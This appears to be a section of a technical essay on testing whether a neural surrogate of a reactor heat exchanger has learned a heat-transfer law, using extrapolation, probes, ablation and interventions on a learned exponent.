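### Same outputs, different internals

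Substitution works best when the designers have set aside a part of the model for the law. Even perfect predictions are weak evidence of how an ordinary network calculates them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input.

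One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Kumar and colleagues made the other by training the same architecture, with new random weights, to copy the first network's picture of a skull by gradient descent. The two pictures are practically identical. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers of the bred network and persists, whereas the trained network's layers contain a patchwork of irregular patterns and the two sides become symmetric only at the output.

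The difference matters when someone changes a weight. In the bred network, changing certain single weights opens the skull's mouth or makes one eye wink, and the picture still looks like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture in ways that have no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues chose the published examples to show both networks at their best, and they released the complete set. These image networks are very different from a plant model, but they show that two models can agree on every input and still calculate their outputs differently. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), commenting on this work, describes the general problem as representations that match in observations but differ under intervention.

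Interventions don't always settle whether a match reflects a learned mechanism either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, a logical operation that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations of how it worked.

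They tried two common strategies. In one, they looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR by themselves, then for logic gates that fit the neurons' activity. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 interpretations each. In the other, they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could correspond to the algorithm's intermediate steps. A correspondence counted as perfect only if changing those neurons always had the same effect as changing the matching step. They found 159 perfect correspondences, including some for each algorithm.

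The number of explanations grew with network size. With five neurons in each hidden layer, the median count under the first strategy was 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but didn't bring it down to one.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic option of accepting an explanation if it predicts what the network will do and allows people to control it, even when other explanations also qualify. This seems reasonable for a surrogate, because an operator needs to know that the predicted heat transfer will respond correctly in untested conditions, and doesn't need proof that the network contains one unique copy of the Dittus-Boelter relation. The surrogate may also be an easier case than XOR, which has only four combinations of inputs. A heat-transfer law has to hold over a continuous range of flows, and that should rule out many candidate explanations.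 Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger ones has to show why.

### Extrapolation as a test

A formula and a table of its values can agree throughout the training range but give different values outside it. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues give the example of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, trained to predict the area of a rectangle from its sides. It approximates the product well within the training range, but its predictions stay flat outside it. If the longest side in training was 10 m, the forest predicts an area of at most about 100 m² for a 20 m square, whose actual area is 400 m².

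Neural networks usually fail less obviously. Far enough outside the training data, a ReLU network continues in a straight line. Suppose that three models all have the correct h at the highest training flow, and that the true exponent is 0.8. One stays flat, one continues in a straight line with the correct slope, and one follows a power law with an exponent of 0.87. Their errors in h at higher flows would be:

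| Flow, as a multiple of the highest training flow | Flat | Straight line | Power law, exponent 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −43% | +3% | +5% |
| 4 | −67% | +12% | +10% |
| 10 | −84% | +30% | +17% |

Doubling the flow is enough to show that the flat model is wrong. But at that flow the straight line looks more accurate than the power law, even though only the power law has the right form. An extrapolation test therefore has to go well beyond the training range, and a plot of the local exponent is more informative than the error at a single point.

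Failure outside the training range can be ambiguous too, because the physics may change there. A surrogate that had learned the turbulent correlation perfectly would still be wrong in flows where natural convection dominates.

People sometimes supply the law themselves when they extrapolate, and then success says little about the network. Vaillant, Oliveira Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Model for Heat Transfer Prediction in Impinging Jet Arrays*, trained networks to predict how well jets of air cool a plate. Each network returns a map of the Nusselt number over the plate. The training simulations had Reynolds numbers below 2,000, because a simulation at 10,000 took about eight times as much computing. To reach 10,000, Vaillant and colleagues multiplied the network's map by a factor from a published correlation:

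$$Nu(10{,}000) = Nu(2{,}000)\left(\frac{10{,}000}{2{,}000}\right)^{0.574} \approx 2.52\;Nu(2{,}000)$$

For the array of five jets, the average error rose from 0.016 to 0.11 of the highest Nusselt number on the map, and the root-mean-square error rose from 0.64 to 8.4. Some of the increase in root-mean-square error is unavoidable because the Nusselt numbers are about 2.5 times as large, but after allowing for this, the error is still about five times as large as before.

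The maps kept their main features, and Vaillant and colleagues expect a controller with temperature sensors to correct for the remaining errors. Those errors could come from the exponent, since a change of 0.06 would alter every value by 10%. They could also come from the pattern, since multiplying the whole map by one number can't represent any change in how the jets interact at higher speed. In either case, the comparison tests the imposed scaling, because the factor of 2.52 would have been the same even if the network had been wrong about the effect of flow between 500 and 2,000.

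In *Mathematical Modeling and Error Estimation for the Thermal Dunking Problem*, Guo, Kaneko and colleagues (2025) similarly use data for one part of the model and correlations for another. They study a solid object suddenly plunged into a fluid at a different temperature. Published correlations for h usually cover only a few standard shapes, so Guo and colleagues learn a characteristic length for other shapes and use it to extend the correlations. They validate their results with detailed simulations at Reynolds numbers up to 10,000. Agreement across that range supports using the correlation for new shapes, but it isn't evidence that a network discovered how heat transfer depends on speed, because the correlation already contained that dependence.

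The reactor surrogate's designers could test it by extrapolation. They could train one version with equation 7 and another with an unrestricted network in place of that equation, both on flows up to 0.05 kg/s, then compare their predictions with SAM's at 0.14 kg/s. If only the version with equation 7 did well, its accuracy would come from the power law the designers built in. If the unrestricted version also followed the 0.8 power at nearly three times its highest training flow, that would be much better evidence of learning.

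### Looking for heat transfer inside the network

Extrapolation tests a mechanism through the model's outputs, but anyone with access to the weights can also examine its internal calculations. As of late 2026, interpretability tools can only partly explain how a large network works. The question about the reactor surrogate is narrower than explaining a whole network, and its designers know where the relevant calculation should be.

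A linear probe is the easiest test to try. The analyst would calculate the exchanger's conductance from SAM's temperatures and fit a weighted sum of the surrogate's activations to it. A high score would mean very little, because the surrogate receives the flow as an input, and between 0.05 and 0.14 kg/s a linear function of the flow fits its 0.8 power with an R² of about 0.999. The probe could therefore succeed on a network that had learned nothing about heat transfer. Running it on an untrained network would show how much of the score comes from the input. Even if the trained network scored much higher, that would only show that the information is present in its activations. Vafa and colleagues point out that probes can't distinguish which of several decodable quantities a model uses.

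Removing the component tests whether the surrogate uses it. If the analyst sets the messages across an exchanger to zero, the forecast should show no heat crossing it. With the heater still supplying 5 kW, a primary loop holding 10 kg of water would warm by about 7 °C per minute, ignoring losses to the room, while the secondary loop cooled. If the forecast hardly changes, the surrogate must be representing the exchange somewhere else. A bad forecast is harder to interpret, because the network never received a zero message in training and may fail for that reason. Replacing the message with its average over many runs disturbs the network less.

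### Changing α in the trained surrogate

Small changes to α avoid most of this problem and give a numerical prediction. Unless the network is retrained, they can show how it uses α but not whether the data determine α.

Suppose that the analyst lowers α from 0.87 to 0.77 for the exchanger edges in all three layers, without retraining. Equation 7 uses flows on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowering the power of a number below 1 makes the result larger. If the lower bound of the scale is zero and the upper bound is 0.15 kg/s, the conductance should change as follows when both loops have the same flow:

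| Flow in both loops (kg/s) | Predicted change in conductance | A 10 °C difference across the exchanger becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +12% | 9.0 °C |
| 0.075 | +7% | 9.3 °C |
| 0.10 | +4% | 9.6 °C |
| 0.14 | +1% | 9.9 °C |

The last column assumes that the same amount of heat crosses the exchanger before and after the change. Some of these differences are smaller than the surrogate's forecast errors, but they should still be measurable. The surrogate always gives the same output for the same input, so most of its errors cancel when the analyst compares it with a slightly altered copy.

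The exponent from a sweep should also fall by 0.10. If it falls by only 0.05, later parts of the network are damping the effect, as layer normalisation might. If it doesn't fall at all, α has almost no effect on the network's predictions, and a match with 0.8 would not explain how the network makes them.

It is just as important that changing α for the exchangers doesn't alter how long warm water takes to travel along a pipe, and that any heat leaving the primary side still arrives on the secondary side. If lowering α also makes water travel faster through the pipes, or makes the secondary side gain more heat than the primary side loses, the parameter mixes several effects, like the weights in the trained skull network. A plot of every node's temperature before and after the change would show this.

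Copying the exchanger's conductance from one run into another can separate flow's effect on heat transfer from its other effects. The analyst starts two runs from the same temperatures, one with flows of 0.07 kg/s and the other with 0.14, and copies the conductance from the faster run into the slower one at each layer. If the surrogate works as described, heat should begin to cross the exchanger about 1.8 times as fast as it did without the change, while the water in the pipes still moves at the slower speed. The designers could repeat the test at other flows and compare the heat transfer with SAM's. If the heat transfer follows the copied conductance each time, the surrogate is using the component as a heat-transfer law, even if its exponent is 0.87 and not 0.8.
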